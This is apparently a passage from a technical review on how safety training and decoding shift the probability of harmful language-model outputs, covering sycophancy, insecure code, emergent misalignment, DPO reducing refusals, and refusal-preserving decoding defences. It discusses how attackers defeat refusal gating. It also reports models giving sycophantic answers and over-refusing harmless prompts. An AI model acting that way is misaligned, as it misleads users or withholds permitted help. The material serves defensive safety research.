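There is less evidence on sycophancy. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) compares methods for making models resist pressure from a user without becoming stubborn. It tests them on five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, first using greedy decoding and then sampling with three random seeds. Every average score under sampling was within four points of the greedy score.

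If giving in to pressure depended mostly on unlucky draws, greedy decoding should have produced clearly better scores. But the scores rate the methods, not how often the models were sycophantic, and the sampling settings were conservative. Three of the models used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p with p = 0.8. With those settings, an option with a probability of 80% is the only one that survives truncation, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding. The small gap between greedy and sampled scores is consistent with flattery being the most likely answer to some questions, but we can't tell from it how many.

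### Insecure code

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave each of seven models 500 ordinary programming requests in security-sensitive areas, at temperature 0. Their tool found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged by model from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and by area from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. If greedy output approximates the mode, the model's most likely answer was insecure in more than half of cases.

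Blain and Noiseux suggest that the vulnerabilities come from training data. C programs on the internet mostly omit the check that stops a memory-size calculation from overflowing, and the models omit it too. Instructions to follow security best practices lowered the vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8% in a smaller test with 50 requests and five models.

When later asked to review 89 of their own provably flawed programs, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. But the review included only flawed programs, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

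Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the detection tool, and other tools find far fewer flaws. In the smaller test, CodeQL, a widely used code analyser, found none of the 90 flaws that their tool had proved with a formal solver. Studies that rely on CodeQL may therefore count some insecure programs as secure.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) sampled 100 programs per scenario from six open code models at T = 0.1. Without security training, 66% to 75% of the working programs were secure, so insecure code was in the minority on average. But in some scenarios, nearly every program may have been insecure. Sampling at T = 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so an insecure pattern with a 60% chance at T = 1 has a 98% chance. If a single choice of pattern determines whether a program is secure, the models probably wrote almost entirely insecure code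 in a quarter to a third of the scenarios. After training that pushed the models towards secure patterns, 80% to 99% of working programs were secure.

Samples at higher temperature show more about individual prompts. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), nine models each wrote browser extensions for 140 scenarios, making 12 attempts per scenario at temperature 1. GPT-4o wrote 115 vulnerable extensions in 1,680 attempts, all in 41 of the scenarios. If every scenario had carried the same risk, about 80 would have produced at least one vulnerable extension.

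Even in the affected scenarios, an average of only 2.8 of GPT-4o's 12 attempts were vulnerable, and the other models averaged between 2.6 and 4.8. Insecure code was therefore usually a minority outcome, but GPT-4o produced the same kind of flaw in 8 of 12 attempts at an extension that saves images by drag and drop. The overall rates may be low partly because the system prompt asked for secure code and the analyser looked for only a few types of flaw.

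Models also often write flawed cryptographic code. Manolov and colleagues sampled five programs per prompt from seven models and found consistently high rates of flawed programs, even when the prompt explicitly asked for secure code. GPT-4o judged the programs, and its labels matched experts' labels about 86% of the time on an audited sample. The rates pool programs from many prompts, so they don't show how many prompts led to mostly insecure programs. Blain and Noiseux's figure for cryptography was 25%, the lowest of their five categories, but they used different prompts and a different detector, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

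### What temperature does to insecure code

If insecure code patterns are a model's most likely output, raising the temperature should make them less common. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report this effect for eight older code models in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*. The share of secure programs rose for every model between T = 0 and T = 1, including from 42% to 79% for CodeLlama-7B. They argue that greedy decoding reproduces the most common patterns in the training data, while sampling reaches rarer, secure ones.

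The rise is too large to come from a choice between one secure and one insecure pattern for each prompt. At T = 0, CodeLlama failed to write a secure program for 58% of the prompts. If a secure pattern loses to an insecure one under greedy decoding, it has a probability of at most 50% at T = 1. The overall secure share could then reach at most 71%, which is the original 42% plus half of the other 58%. One possible explanation is that many different secure programs are each less likely than the standard insecure one but more likely in total. The most likely answer would then be harmful even though most of the probability was on safe answers.

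Another possible explanation is that the programs changed in other ways. Programs that don't compile count as not secure, although Lee and colleagues say the effect persists when they control for this. Each setting has only 81 programs per model, and the published results don't fully agree. CodeLlama's programs average 62% secure across the six temperature settings, but the pooled figure for the same number of programs is 55%.

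GPT-4o showed no such trend in *When AI Takes the Wheel*. The vulnerable share stayed between 5.5% and 7.1% at five temperatures from 0 to 2, with 840 extensions at each. The overall share can stay flat even if flaws become more common in scenarios where they were rare and less common in those where they were usual. The comparison is also weaker than one based on 840 independent answers per temperature, because six nearly identical answers at T = 0 provide little more information than one.

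Security training should reverse the effect. Once the secure pattern is the favourite, the formula predicts that a lower temperature makes insecure code rarer.

More recent models still repeat the same vulnerabilities in the code they write. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, examined programs from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The same kinds of vulnerability kept appearing with the same software features, even when the application or the wording of the task changed. They attribute this to stable coding habits. By contrast, rewording a request that a model usually refuses can change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude.

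### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives harmlessness scores for individual questions put to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Before the insecure-code training, the instruction-tuned model averaged 100 with no spread on both of the following questions:

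| Question label | Base model | After insecure-code training |
|---|---|---|
| "what is your wish" | 89.8 ± 21.7 | 77.8 ± 32.3 |
| "I feel bored" | 97.4 ± 5.6 | 83.0 ± 28.9 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation. If scores run from 0 to 100, these figures limit the share of harmful answers, though they don't give it exactly. On the first question, the average score is 77.8, which is 22.2 points short of 100. An answer that scores 50 or less falls at least 50 points short, so at most 22.2/50, or 44%, of the answers can score that low. The standard deviation also sets a minimum. If every answer scored above 50, an average of 77.8 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 25. The actual figure is 32.3, which requires at least 8% of answers to score 50 or less. The same reasoning gives a range of 5% to 34% for the second question.

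The training therefore moved low-scoring answers out of the far tail, but they remained a minority on these two questions. A lower temperature would probably make these answers rarer, but not the insecure patterns that a model favours. The scores also fell below the base model's, which suggests that the training did more than undo the earlier instruction training.

### Biased judgements

The harm from bias may appear only across many answers. Suppose a model compares pairs of equally qualified job candidates, one man and one woman, and recommends the man 55% of the time. A judge who reads one recommendation at a time has nothing to flag, so the harmful mass is zero by the usual definition. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the man's share to 60%. If the model leans the same way on every pair, greedy decoding raises it to 100%. A test for this kind of harm has to compare many answers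 instead of labelling each one.

### Errors and harms

The refusal studies count answers that would help someone do damage on purpose. A wrong answer or a missing check is arguably an error rather than a harm in that sense, since the user usually doesn't want it.

The answer depends on what "harmful" means. If it means helping with a request that the model should refuse, harmful answers to plainly worded requests are mostly in the low-probability tail for the safety-trained models tested. If it also covers falsehoods and security flaws, harmful answers are in the high-probability centre for many factual questions and programming tasks. The broader sense is partly justified, because an unintended flaw can do as much damage as a deliberate one. Blain and Noiseux used a flaw in one generated program to extract every record from a test database, including a made-up credit card number. But the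 broader sense also includes errors that harm almost nobody, such as a wrong answer about Greenland's national animal.

Even within one kind of harm, the answer can depend on the threshold for counting an output as harmful. Blain and Noiseux's tool flagged 55.8% of 3,500 programs but formally proved a flaw in only 1,055 of them, or 30%. Insecure code is therefore the usual result of these requests if a flag is enough to count, but only a large minority of results if proof is required.

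## Where probability goes when training pushes an answer down

Suppose a developer finds a harmful answer and trains the model to make it less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers still sum to 1, so any probability this answer loses must go to others. The model becomes safer if the probability goes to refusals, but it can also go to other harmful answers.

### One training step on a softmax

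The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities is called the softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / sum over j of exp(zⱼ)

For simplicity, treat each whole answer as one option with its own score z. For an unwanted answer y, log p(y) is its score minus the logarithm of that sum. The derivative of log p(y) is 1 − p(y) with respect to y's own score, and −p(j) with respect to the score of any other answer j. A training step of size η that lowers log p(y) therefore makes these changes:

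- y's score falls by η × (1 − p(y));
- every other score rises by η × p(j).

The likeliest of the other answers gets the largest rise. Suppose there are three answers and a step with η = 1 pushes C down:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.783 |
| B | 0.29 | +0.29 | 0.215 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

C loses less than one percentage point, but A gains more than eight, about nine-tenths of it from B. B becomes less likely even though its score rises, because A's score rises by more. A second step of the same size takes A to 0.865, although C had almost nothing left to lose. (In KL-penalised reward maximisation, by contrast, a lower reward for C alone would leave the ratio of A to B unchanged.)

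If A is a refusal and B and C are harmful, the first step cuts the total probability of harmful answers from 30% to 21.7%. If B is the refusal and A and C are harmful, the same step raises it from 71% to 78.5%, even though the step trained against a harmful answer.

For a small step, another answer j gains probability only if

p(j) > (sum of all squared probabilities) − p(y)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.574 − 0.01 = 0.564, so A gains probability and B loses it. If the step lowers A's probability instead, the right-hand side is negative, and B rises to 0.423 and C to 0.011. When one answer dominates, penalising it spreads probability across the other answers, while penalising a rare answer makes the dominant one more probable.

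### Both answers in a pair can become less likely

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the starting model as the reference point. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × {log[p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)]})

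where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p_ref the reference model's probability, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that this loss depends only on the margin between the two answers and doesn't directly constrain the probability of either one. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 10% to 2% and the rejected one from 5% to 0.1%. Their ratio rises from 2 to 20, so the loss falls, but the total probability of all other answers grows from 85% to 97.9%. The loss doesn't measure whether those other answers are safe.

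In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied where probability goes when training pushes an answer down. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, first on the preferred answers alone and then with DPO. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these log-probabilities eventually fell during DPO.

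The probability had gone to the most likely tokens. At each position in the preferred answer, Ren and Sutherland took the most likely next token and added up the log-probabilities. In one experiment, the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They call this shift towards the most likely tokens the squeezing effect, and show that it is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and the penalised answer is already unlikely. Rejected answers written by people or other models are often unlikely under the model being trained.

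The measured next-token distributions became sharper, but the most likely tokens at successive positions don't necessarily form an answer the model would write. The experiment also didn't measure refusals. If the softmax derivation fully explained where probability goes, DPO should be fairly safe on plain harmful requests, since the most likely response to them is usually a refusal.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

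*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the opposite happened. The experiment used 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and two models that already had some safety training. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt at temperature 1. A judge labelled the answers, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts, with no attempt to preserve helpfulness.

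| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but they dropped similarly on held-out prompts. For Llama, the share of answers that didn't refuse rose from about a quarter to two-thirds, so training meant to strengthen refusals moved compliance from a minority outcome to the centre. Some of these answers may be harmless, since the judge checked only for refusals.

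Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred answers' log-probability while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a differently worded refusal, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. More than 70% of the preference pairs contained two refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal over another.

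They also produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over runs with different prompts. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. By step 100, most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, so the reversal in meaning was temporary, though a developer who stopped training early could still end up with the reversed model.

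### Why similar answers do the damage

The softmax derivation assumes that each answer has its own score. Under that assumption, DPO could never make a preferred one-word answer less likely. Raising "No" lowers every other word's score by η times its probability, and lowering "Never" raises the same scores by the same amounts. These changes cancel, so the score for "No" ends up η higher and the score for "Never" η lower. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred answer can't become less likely in the simplified setting that Ren and Sutherland used to derive squeezing, so squeezing alone can't explain displacement.

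Real models share parameters across answers. The score of a token v is the dot product W_v · h, where h is the hidden state (the model's final activations for the text so far) and W_v is a vector specific to that token. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_preferred − W_rejected, which changes the score of every token whose vector has a component in that direction.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers and stay fixed, and one step moves h by exactly this difference, (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1):

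| Token | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (−1, −1) | +1 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

"No" and "Never" share the first number, which might stand for negation, so the subtraction cancels it and the step does nothing to encourage negation. The step moves h away from whatever distinguishes "Never" from "No", and "Yes" lies in that direction. The preferred word is now 16 times as likely as the rejected one, up from 6 times, but "Yes" is now the most likely word.

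Ren and Sutherland's general framework allows for this sharing. It includes a term for how strongly an update on one text changes the scores for another, and the simple derivation is the special case in which each answer affects only itself. Their experiments also show the sharing. Rephrasings of the preferred answers lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, although the models had trained on neither.

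### Predicting the damage and filtering the data

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is the dot product of H⁺ and H⁻ minus the squared length of H⁺, and a higher score predicts more displacement. If H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with H⁻ = (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, and one with H⁻ = (−1, 2) scores −1 − 10 = −11.

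To test the score, they trained models on separate groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its preferred answers fell, without exception. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, didn't predict the falls.

The raw score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, so for the safety data Razin and colleagues averaged the hidden states instead of adding them. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs, and training on either kind of matched pair alone reduced refusals.

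They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 per model. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, which could limit the drop in refusals but wouldn't by itself make the models refuse more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

Training on human-labelled pairs, each containing one clear refusal and one clear non-refusal, also avoided the drop. This comparison is less controlled because the learning rate was five times lower than for the original data.

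### Later results on safety training

DPO doesn't always reduce refusals. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) applied it to models already trained on example refusals. Llama's refusal rate rose from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful prompts and from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless ones. DPO had opposite effects on different models. Results also varied between runs. With another set of preference pairs, one Llama run refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and another refused 74.8%.

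DPO can also improve the margin without changing what the model usually writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. One produced nearly perfect training metrics, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. The metrics compare two fixed answers, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it picks when writing freely. If a refusal's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand while the rejected answer stays rare, the margin improves a thousandfold, but the model still almost always complies.

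Similar effects occur in reinforcement learning, where models sample their own answers and are penalized for wrong ones. A theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a study of models that use tools, shows that the probability of correct answers rises less or even falls when the wrong answers are improbable or have hidden states similar to those of correct answers.

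Two papers differ on whether penalties narrow a model's outputs. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that rewards and penalties both push probability towards the top-ranked token. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training only on wrong answers kept entropy higher than training only on correct ones. The softmax rule suggests that penalties can have either effect, since penalising a dominant wrong answer spreads probability and penalising a rare one concentrates it.

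### Changing the loss instead of the data

Several remedies keep all the pairs and try to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling. The simplest adds ordinary training on that answer to the DPO loss. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, this adds a non-negative term to the rate of change of log p(y⁺). In their safety experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead weakens the push against the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model, and reports less displacement. It gives a condition that a loss must meet to prevent displacement, but doesn't prove that the condition is sufficient.

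Filtering has a drawback if the discarded pairs contain useful information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that they do, and proposes MixDPO, which trains on difficult pairs in a different way. MixDPO outperformed two losses designed to prevent displacement on a general preference dataset, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would protect refusals.

It is also unclear how much these changes help overall. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Li (2026) compared 20 DPO variants and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found that none beat the original.

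Ren and Sutherland propose a different fix, training on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answer is then no longer rare when DPO pushes it down, so squeezing is weaker. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude chose them 60% of the time. But both the preferred and the rejected answers in their datasets were mostly reasonable. With safety data, the extra stage would teach the model harmful answers and rely on DPO to suppress them afterwards.

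### Pushing down one wording

Harmful mass is the total probability of every harmful wording, so penalising one text may barely change it. In the earlier toy example, a million harmful answers share 60% of the probability, so eliminating one would lower the total by only 0.00006 percentage points. To make a real difference, the penalty must also lower the probability of the other harmful wordings.

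Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget specific content, suggests that lowering an answer's probability may not remove its content. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) examined two methods that push down target answers and found that both at first raised the probability of other likely answers. Most were close in meaning to the targets, so the model gave the same content in other words. Ren and Sutherland, however, found that rephrasings of rejected answers became less likely along with the originals. Both results are possible if an update lowers the probability of similar texts through the shared parameters, while the softmax raises the probability of those that are already likely.

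*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar problem with individual tokens. When unlearning suppressed a model's top token, the second-ranked token, which could also be sensitive, took its place. Further suppression spread the probability over random tokens and damaged the model's ability to write coherently.

Penalties work better when a good alternative is already likely. *ExPO* (2025) concludes this for reasoning tasks, using a softmax with separate scores. If a model usually answers a harmful request, a developer would therefore need to raise the probability of refusals directly as well as penalise harmful answers.

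## Safety methods that act only on the tail

Some safety methods delete or penalise only a model's unlikely answers and leave its usual ones alone. These methods can achieve more on a given prompt when a larger share of the harmful probability mass lies among those unlikely answers.

### What a cut can achieve

Suppose a method keeps a centre with total probability c, discards all other answers and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the centre contains harmful mass h, the total after the cut is

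harmful mass after the cut = h / c

Here are two prompts for which the method keeps 90% of the probability:

| Harmful mass before | Harmful mass in the kept 90% | Harmful mass in the discarded 10% | Harmful mass after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.1% |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 61.1% |

The cut works well on the first prompt because 40% of the probability it discards is harmful, compared with about 1% of what it keeps. On the second prompt, 50% of what it discards is harmful, compared with 61% of the centre, which it keeps. The cut therefore removes an eighth of the safe probability but a twelfth of the harmful probability, making harmful answers slightly more common.

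In general, if H is the harmful mass before the cut, harm falls only when

(H − h) / (1 − c) > h / c

or in words, when harmful answers make up a larger share of the tail than of the centre.

The size of the tail also limits the benefit. Discarding 10% of the probability can remove at most 0.1 of harmful mass, so the second prompt's probability of a harmful answer cannot fall below 0.5/0.9, or 56%. At worst, when every discarded answer is safe, the cut raises the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%.

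A system could instead give a fixed refusal whenever the model draws an answer from the tail. The harmful mass is then h, which is 1% for the first prompt and 55% for the second. This version never makes harm more common, but it still leaves the centre unchanged.

The limit applies to real models too. Keeping only the top two tokens at each step would remove none of the 21% harmful mass that Kapoor and colleagues estimated for Mistral-7B.

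The choice of metric can hide a tail-only method's failure to remove harmful outputs in the centre. Suppose that 95 of 100 requests each have a 1% chance of a harmful answer, all of it in the tail, and the other five each have a 90% chance, all of it in the centre. Sampling only from the top 90% of the probability removes the harmful answers for the 95 requests but makes every answer to the other five harmful. With 50 samples per request, the attack success rate (the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer) falls from about 43% to 5%. But the average chance that a single answer is harmful falls only from about 5.5% to 5%.

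### Keeping refusals at high temperature

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a decoding method for people who want varied output, and therefore a high temperature, without losing the model's refusals. The method checks whether the greedy answer is a refusal before it samples anything:

1. The software processes the prompt once and stores the result, so it can start an answer from the same point twice.
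2. It writes up to three tokens greedily and compares the text with a list of refusal openings after each one. The text passes if it already begins with a listed opening or could still become one, as "I" could become "I cannot".
3. If the text fails, the software deletes it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text passes, greedy decoding continues. The software returns the finished greedy answer unless a later token breaks the match, in which case it deletes the text and samples.

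The list combines common refusal phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned from each model's refusals. The software deletes the greedy text before sampling, so the check does not change the distribution of answers to these prompts.

How much the method discards therefore depends on the prompt. When it finds a refusal, it keeps only that answer, so h is zero. Otherwise it discards nothing, and the harmful mass stays at H.

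The researchers tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, with ten samples per prompt at each temperature. At T = 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the greedy refusals on average, and refusal-gated decoding preserved 98.3%. The table shows how often at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer that didn't refuse, among prompts whose greedy answer was a refusal:

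| Model | Ordinary sampling, T = 2 | Refusal-gated, T = 2 | Greedy refusals the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 11.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.4% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 20.3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38.2% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The remaining failures come mostly from refusals with unusual openings, such as a change of subject or an objection to the request. These refusals were also more likely than the rest to be lost when answers were sampled. When the check missed one of Llama's refusals, the sampled answer failed to refuse 40% of the time, compared with about 8% for Llama's refusals overall under ordinary sampling.

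The check adds 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts the model answers. Writing a complete greedy answer first would nearly double that response time.

However, the paper acknowledges that the method can't help when the greedy answer is itself harmful. One of the three benchmarks included 1,000 plainly worded harmful prompts. At T = 2, Llama-3.1-8B refused 71.9% of them under ordinary sampling and 75.7% with the check. It failed to refuse the rest mostly because its greedy answers didn't refuse them either. Qwen3.8-27B improved more, from 78.7% to 89.2%, though part of that gain came from replacing incoherent text with refusals.

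The method preserves mistaken refusals as well. On the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% under ordinary sampling and 68.5% with the check.

A small change in a prompt can remove the protection. If a model has only two possible openings, compliance and refusal, and complies 49% of the time, the method reduces compliance to zero. If different wording raises compliance to 51%, compliance becomes the greedy answer, and the user gets it about half the time at T = 1. An attacker therefore only needs to make compliance more likely than refusal at the point where the two responses diverge.

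For prompts that the model already tends to refuse, refusal-gated decoding can remove a large amount of harmful mass without changing the centre. Mistral-7B's greedy answer was safe for every request that Kapoor and colleagues tested, so the method could in principle remove most of the 21% that a top-two rule would leave. Prompts with a harmful greedy answer would require changing the centre, which refusal-gated decoding doesn't do.

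### Raising refusals that an attack has pushed down

An older method, *SafeDecoding* (2024), addresses the opposite case, in which an attack has already made compliance the most likely response. Xu, Jiang and colleagues observed that refusal words such as "Sorry" often remain among the top tokens even then. The safe answers are in the tail in this case, so a tail cut could delete them.

SafeDecoding makes these refusal words more likely with the help of a second model, the expert. To train it, Xu and colleagues had the original model answer 36 harmful requests, kept the answers that GPT-4 judged to be effective refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. For each of the first few tokens of an answer, the software then finds tokens that rank high in both models and gives each one a new score:

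new score = p(v) + α × [p_expert(v) − p(v)]

Here p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, and α sets how strongly to follow the expert. The software rescales the scores to sum to 1. With α = 1 the result is simply the expert's probabilities, and a larger α exaggerates the difference between the two models. Here is an invented example with α = 3:

| First token | Original model | Expert | Combined |
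|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "I" (starts a refusal) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The expert also gives "Sure" a higher probability than the refusal here, but by a smaller margin than the original model does, which is enough to put the refusal first in the combined distribution. After the first few tokens, the original model continues alone, and the opening usually determines the rest of the response.

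Xu and colleagues tested five models from that period against six attacks and report that SafeDecoding reduced attack success more than six other defences did, without making the models less helpful. The retest in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found a much higher cost for Llama-3.1-8B. It gives these results at T = 2:

| Benchmark | Refused when it should: SafeDecoding | Refused when it should: refusal-gated | Answered when it should: SafeDecoding | Answered when it should: refusal-gated |
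|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| XSTest | 98.1% | 96.3% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

With SafeDecoding, the model refused many harmful prompts that it would otherwise have answered, so the method did change the centre. But the model also refused most of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, which resemble the harmful ones in topic. The comparison may exaggerate this problem, because the expert model was a version of Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. The test also used plainly worded prompts without jailbreak attacks, so it doesn't measure protection against those attacks, which is SafeDecoding's main purpose.

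Changing the centre produces both the benefit and the drawback. Once an attack has made a harmful answer the most likely one, a defence has to make refusal more likely than compliance. If the expert refuses too readily, the defence can do the same for harmless prompts.

### Training on answers the model rarely gives

Decoding methods have to run every time someone uses the model. Training could instead remove rare harmful answers permanently, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the model samples fewer harmful answers as training succeeds, so the remaining ones are hard to find.

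RePULSe, a method described by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, looks for these answers deliberately. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = −(average reward of answers drawn from p) + a × (average of log p(y) over answers drawn from σ)

The first term rewards the model p for good answers, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lowers the probability of answers drawn from another distribution, σ, which favours bad ones. Each training step treats σ as fixed, and a sets the weight of this second term. The distribution σ is

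σ(y) = p(y) × exp(−b × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward, b sets the strength of the preference for bad answers, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is tilting in reverse, since it makes an answer more likely when its reward is low.

Suppose safe answers have a total probability of 0.999 and a reward of 2, and harmful answers have a total probability of 0.001 and a reward of −5. With b = 1, the harmful answers get a weight of 0.001 × e⁵, or 0.148, and the safe ones get 0.999 × e⁻², or 0.135. Harmful answers now come up in about 52% of draws instead of 0.1%.

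Sampling from σ directly is impractical, so RePULSe trains a second model to imitate it and corrects the remaining mismatch with importance weights. Training penalises the second model most for missing kinds of bad answer that σ contains. The second model keeps learning as the main model changes, so it can keep producing harmful answers as they become rarer in the main model.

To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on a single prompt with answers of at most two tokens. This let them compute the exact total probability of answers containing words from a list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it, to a much smaller final value, with nearly the same average reward.

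The next experiments trained SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of very bad answers, even though it updated the main model only half as often because half of its samples went to the second model. It also seemed to make GCG attacks less successful, but that test used only ten prompts, with 1,000 samples for each.

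In these larger experiments, an answer counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a fixed threshold. The same reward model guided the search and the training. RePULSe therefore can't find harmful answers that the reward model scores highly, and this evaluation wouldn't reveal them either. The models were also small, and their answers had at most 20 or 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder in well-trained models, so the second model may have few bad answers to learn from. In a capable system, the second model would be dangerous if it leaked, since its purpose is to produce bad answers.

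RePULSe targets rare outputs, but it selects them by reward, not by low probability. If the harmful mass in the example were 60% instead of 0.1%, more than 99.9% of the draws from σ would be harmful, and the penalty would fall on the centre. This is an advantage over a tail cut. However, because of the squeezing effect, the lost probability tends to go to whichever output is already likely. If that output is another harmful answer rather than a refusal, the first term of the loss has to move the centre as well.

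### A wider range of bad examples

Hajra and colleagues also search for unlikely harmful answers, but without a reward model. Their method starts 1,024 partial answers to a request, repeatedly discards those that are improbable or too similar in meaning to others, and then completes the rest. Across four models and four benchmarks, 64 answers found this way included at least one harmful answer for 96% of requests on average, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples.

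They then tested whether this variety makes the answers more useful for safety training. They collected harmful answers in three ways, allowing 64 answers per request each time. Each set served as negative examples for reinforcement learning on the same starting model, with the model's own refusals as positive examples. The attack success rates below allow 64 ordinary samples per request:

| Source of the harmful examples | Attack success rate | Harmful mass per request, if equal for all |
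|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary sampling | 36% | 0.7% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% | 0.8% |
| Hajra and colleagues' method | 24% | 0.4% |

(Diverse beam search is an older method that builds several answers in parallel and penalises overlap between them.)

The last column gives the harmful mass that would produce each success rate if every request had the same harmful mass. Harmful mass varies between requests, so these values are lower limits on the average. They show that a large improvement in the attack success rate can correspond to a change in harmful mass of only one or two percentage points.

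Hajra and colleagues attribute the best result to the wider range of failures in the training data. That is plausible, but their search also tends to find harmful answers to more requests, so some of the gain may come from covering more requests rather than from more varied answers to each one. Training on equal numbers of harmful answers to the same requests would separate the two effects. The success rates also don't measure whether the trained models refuse more harmless prompts.

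If a refusal is already the model's most likely answer, this training doesn't need to change that. If the model usually answers a request, training on its own refusals as positive examples could move the centre too. But if it never refuses the request, there are no such examples, and the developer would have to write a refusal or take one from another model.

### When the tail consists of prompts

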